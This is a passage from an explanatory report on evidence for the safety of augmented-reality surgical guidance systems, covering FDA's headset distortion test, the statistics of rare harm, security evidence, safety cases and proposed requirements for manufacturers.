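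| IEC 62304 | Planning, writing, testing and maintaining medical software, with stricter steps where a failure could seriously injure someone | How accurate a trained model must be |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security work throughout the life of health software, including flaws found after release | How capable an attacker the product must withstand |
| ASTM F2554 | Measuring the static positional accuracy of navigation systems and surgical robots on a test object | The largest acceptable error, and accuracy on moving or soft tissue |

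A company could follow all four standards and still sell a model that misses small arteries. The standards would require the company to consider that hazard and record its decisions, which an investigator could use later.

### How FDA measures distortion in a headset

If the camera picture in a video headset is bent or stretched, a real instrument appears in the wrong place even before the software adds an overlay. In May 2026, FDA's laboratories published a method for measuring this distortion, *Geometric Distortion Measurement Method on Video See-Through Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays*.

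The tester sets up a flat grid of dots, for example nine rows of nine, that covers at least 30 by 30 cm. The dots are 2 to 5 mm wide and less than 4 cm apart. A measuring camera takes the place of the wearer's eye. Its mount turns like an eyeball, around a point about 10 mm behind the lens opening, and measures angles to within 0.1 degree.

First, without the headset, the tester points the camera straight at the central dot and measures the distance *z* to the grid to within 1 mm. Then the tester puts the headset in front of the camera, lined up as it would be with an eye. The tester turns the camera toward each dot as it appears in the headset and records the horizontal angle *φ* and the vertical angle *θ*. These give the dot's apparent position on the grid:

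*x* = *z* tan *φ* and *y* = *z* tan *θ* / cos *φ*

The error is the distance between this position and the dot's true position (*x*₀, *y*₀):

|*d*| = √((*x* − *x*₀)² + (*y* − *y*₀)²)

Suppose the grid is 500 mm away and a dot sits 100 mm to the right of the center. Without distortion, the camera has to turn 11.3 degrees to face the dot. If the dot appears at 11.6 degrees, it seems to be 102.6 mm from the center, an error of 2.6 mm. A distortion of only 0.3 degrees would therefore use up most of the error allowed in many operations.

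The tester repeats this for every dot, maps the errors, and then does the same for the other eye. The map is more useful than an average because it shows where the view is distorted. Distortion at the edge can matter even if the surgeon rarely looks there, because an instrument may enter the view at that point.

The measurements have some uncertainty. At 500 mm, an angle error of 0.1 degree shifts the computed position by about 0.9 mm, so a laboratory verifying a 1 mm limit needs a more precise mount. The method also uses a stationary headset and grid, and it doesn't capture latency, tracking errors or misplaced overlays. It doesn't apply to headsets such as the HoloLens 2, whose wearer sees the patient directly.

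Testing at a second distance is optional, but it should be routine for surgery. The headset's cameras don't sit where the wearer's eyes are, so the error can change with distance.

FDA offers the method for use when no standard or qualified tool exists yet. The agency has not formally qualified the method or evaluated it for any particular use, so a manufacturer can't assume that good results will satisfy a reviewer. But it is one of the few tests designed specifically for such headsets, and its steps are precise enough for a hospital's engineers or an independent laboratory to repeat.

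### From the bench to routine surgery

Bench tests come first because they are cheap and the true answer is known. A team can register a plastic skull 299 times and measure every error. Cadavers add real anatomy and surgical access, and the team can scan them afterwards to see where each screw went. A sensible next step would be shadow deployment, in which the complete system runs during real operations, with blood, smoke and breathing, while the surgeon works conventionally and sees no overlay. The team could then compare the recorded guidance with a later scan without having exposed the patient to wrong guidance.

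Only studies in which surgeons use the overlay can show whether patients do better. They are usually too small to show how often rare harm occurs, and a simple calculation explains why. If a serious event has probability *p* in each operation, the chance of seeing none in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

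(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Operations without a serious event | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,033 | 0.29% |
| 3,600 | 0.083% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The clinical review by Nicolai and colleagues covered 1,033 patients who had surgery with augmented reality. Even if all had used the same system and none had suffered a serious event, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as 0.29%, or about one in 344. A single event would raise that limit to about 0.46%. Alemzadeh's team found a rate of roughly 0.083% for reported injuries and deaths in robotic surgery. To show that a new system does no worse than that, a manufacturer would need about 3,600 operations without an event.

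Comparing two methods takes far more patients. A randomized trial would need about 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in permanent injuries from 10 per 10,000 operations to 4. No manufacturer will run such a trial for a knee guide, and a regulator that required one would keep a better method off the market.

Rare harm therefore shows up mainly after release, when many operations have been done but the data are worse. If hospitals report only one serious event in ten, zero reports from 1,033 operations are compatible with a true rate of 2.9%. Follow-up also has to last long enough to include delayed strokes.

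Software updates also limit the evidence for each version. If surgeons use a system in 2,000 operations a year and its model changes every three months, each version collects data from only 500 operations. Even with no events in those operations, the true event rate for each version could still be 0.6%. The manufacturer can combine data across versions if it can show that the change didn't affect the risk in question. It could plausibly show this for a new menu, but not for a retrained segmentation model.

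### Why event counts don't cover attackers

Let *r* be the risk of serious harm from accidental errors, *q* the chance that someone attacks a given operation, and *s* the chance that the attack causes serious harm. If these risks are small, the total is approximately

*r* + *q* × *s*

If nobody attacked any of the 1,033 operations, *q* was zero and the count contains no information about *s*, because it would have been the same whether attacks always failed or always succeeded. The count doesn't predict future *q* either, because criminals may start attacking a system once it becomes common or someone publishes a flaw.

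Security evidence works differently because the result of a signature check doesn't vary by chance as a registration does. A correctly programmed check rejects every altered file unless someone has the secret key or breaks the mathematics. If testers change one voxel in a signed scan 20 times and the system rejects it every time, the 3/*n* reasoning would still allow a failure rate of around 14%, but that reasoning treats failures as random. The 20 trials mainly show that the developers switched the check on and that it covers the files that matter. Any further confidence has to come from reasoning about keys, access and what an attacker could do instead.

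### Putting both kinds of evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or an openly stated assumption. For a headset that guides spine screws, part of it might look like this:

- **Main claim:** In adults having this operation, guidance causes no more serious injuries than conventional surgery.
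- **Accidental errors:** The overlay rarely exceeds its limit, and the surgeon's independent check catches most of the remaining errors. The evidence is measured error rates, with their confidence limits.
- **Deliberate changes:** Every attacker in the threat model either fails to alter the guidance or triggers a warning before the surgeon acts on it. The evidence is the design of the protections and the results of attempts to break them.
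- **Assumptions:** The hospital installs fixes on time, and the supplier's signing key is secret.

The accidental branch can give an error rate, such as one uncaught error in 1,000 operations. The attack branch should list what an attacker would have to do, without estimating the chance of an attack, because any figure would be a guess. This branch becomes invalid as soon as someone finds an easier method of attack. The branches also interact, because a surgeon's check that relies on the same computer as the overlay may catch many accidental errors but no deliberate ones.

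FDA recommended safety cases for infusion pumps in guidance from 2014, but a safety case doesn't guarantee that a device is safe. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, prepared by people who assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case needs a critical reader who doesn't work for the manufacturer and who gets credit for finding flaws.

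### Is current review enough?

Those who think so have a reasonable case. FDA can ask for data that never appear in a public summary, so a brief summary doesn't prove that the review was superficial. Section 524B gives the agency real power over security. Special controls let it set tests for a new kind of device without waiting for Congress, as it did for TESSA and SportSuite Vision. Delay also harms patients if guided surgery is safer than the alternative. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade group, also told FDA that its draft guidance on AI devices takes a "one-size-fits-all approach" and asked for recommendations suited to each type of AI (RAPS, 2025).

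Critics can point out that early recalls were more common among AI devices without reported clinical validation, and that FDA is short of reviewers. Reuters reported in its investigation into TruDi that FDA had lost many of its AI specialists to staff cuts. The US health department replied that the agency still holds AI devices to the same standards as other devices. Both could be true, since FDA could keep its standards but have fewer people able to apply them. Outsiders can't tell whether reviews have become less thorough, because FDA doesn't publish the questions its reviewers ask.

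The critics have the stronger case on rare errors, unfamiliar hospitals and surgeons who follow wrong guidance. No binding US rule requires every manufacturer of surgical guidance to test for these problems at a stated level of confidence, and the European rules don't set a level. Some manufacturers may run such tests anyway, but hospitals can't tell which ones do unless the manufacturers publish their results. More premarket trials of the usual size would not solve this. Deliberately introducing errors, testing at outside hospitals and attempting attacks would reveal more, and would take hundreds of cases instead of tens of thousands.

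### Requirements for evidence

These requirements apply whether or not they are legally mandatory, and a hospital can write them into its purchase contract. The patient numbers are compromises between certainty and cost.

1. **Safety case.** For each procedure, the manufacturer writes a safety case with separate branches for accidental errors and attacks. An outside reviewer can trace every claim to a test of the software version on sale or to a listed assumption. The manufacturer doesn't use event-free operations as evidence against attacks. Hospitals receive the reviewer's unresolved objections before they buy.
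2. **Shadow deployment.** After the bench and cadaver tests, the complete system runs unseen in at least 59 operations at three or more hospitals that supplied no training data. Independent measurements show that its guidance would have stayed within the procedure's error limit in all of them. Only then do surgeons use the overlay on patients.
3. **Headset distortion.** For every supported video headset, the manufacturer applies FDA's method to both eyes at the nearest and farthest working distances. The largest error at any dot stays within the share of the error budget set aside for the display.
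4. **Claims about rare harm.** Whenever the manufacturer publishes a rate of serious events, it states the number of operations, the software versions, the length of follow-up and the 95% upper limit. At least 95% of the patients have been followed for 30 days. The manufacturer never presents zero events as zero risk.
5. **Model changes.** Every retrained model passes the full accuracy tests on patients whose scans the developers have not used to train, tune or test any earlier version. The count of event-free operations starts again, unless the outside reviewer accepts the reasons for combining versions. Hospitals learn what changed before they install it.
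6. **Monitoring.** At least once a year, the manufacturer publishes the number of operations, malfunctions and injuries for each software version. The system stores the scan, plan, alignment, tracked positions and software version for every operation. In a test with 20 planted faults, investigators who have only these records identify the faulty part in at least 18.
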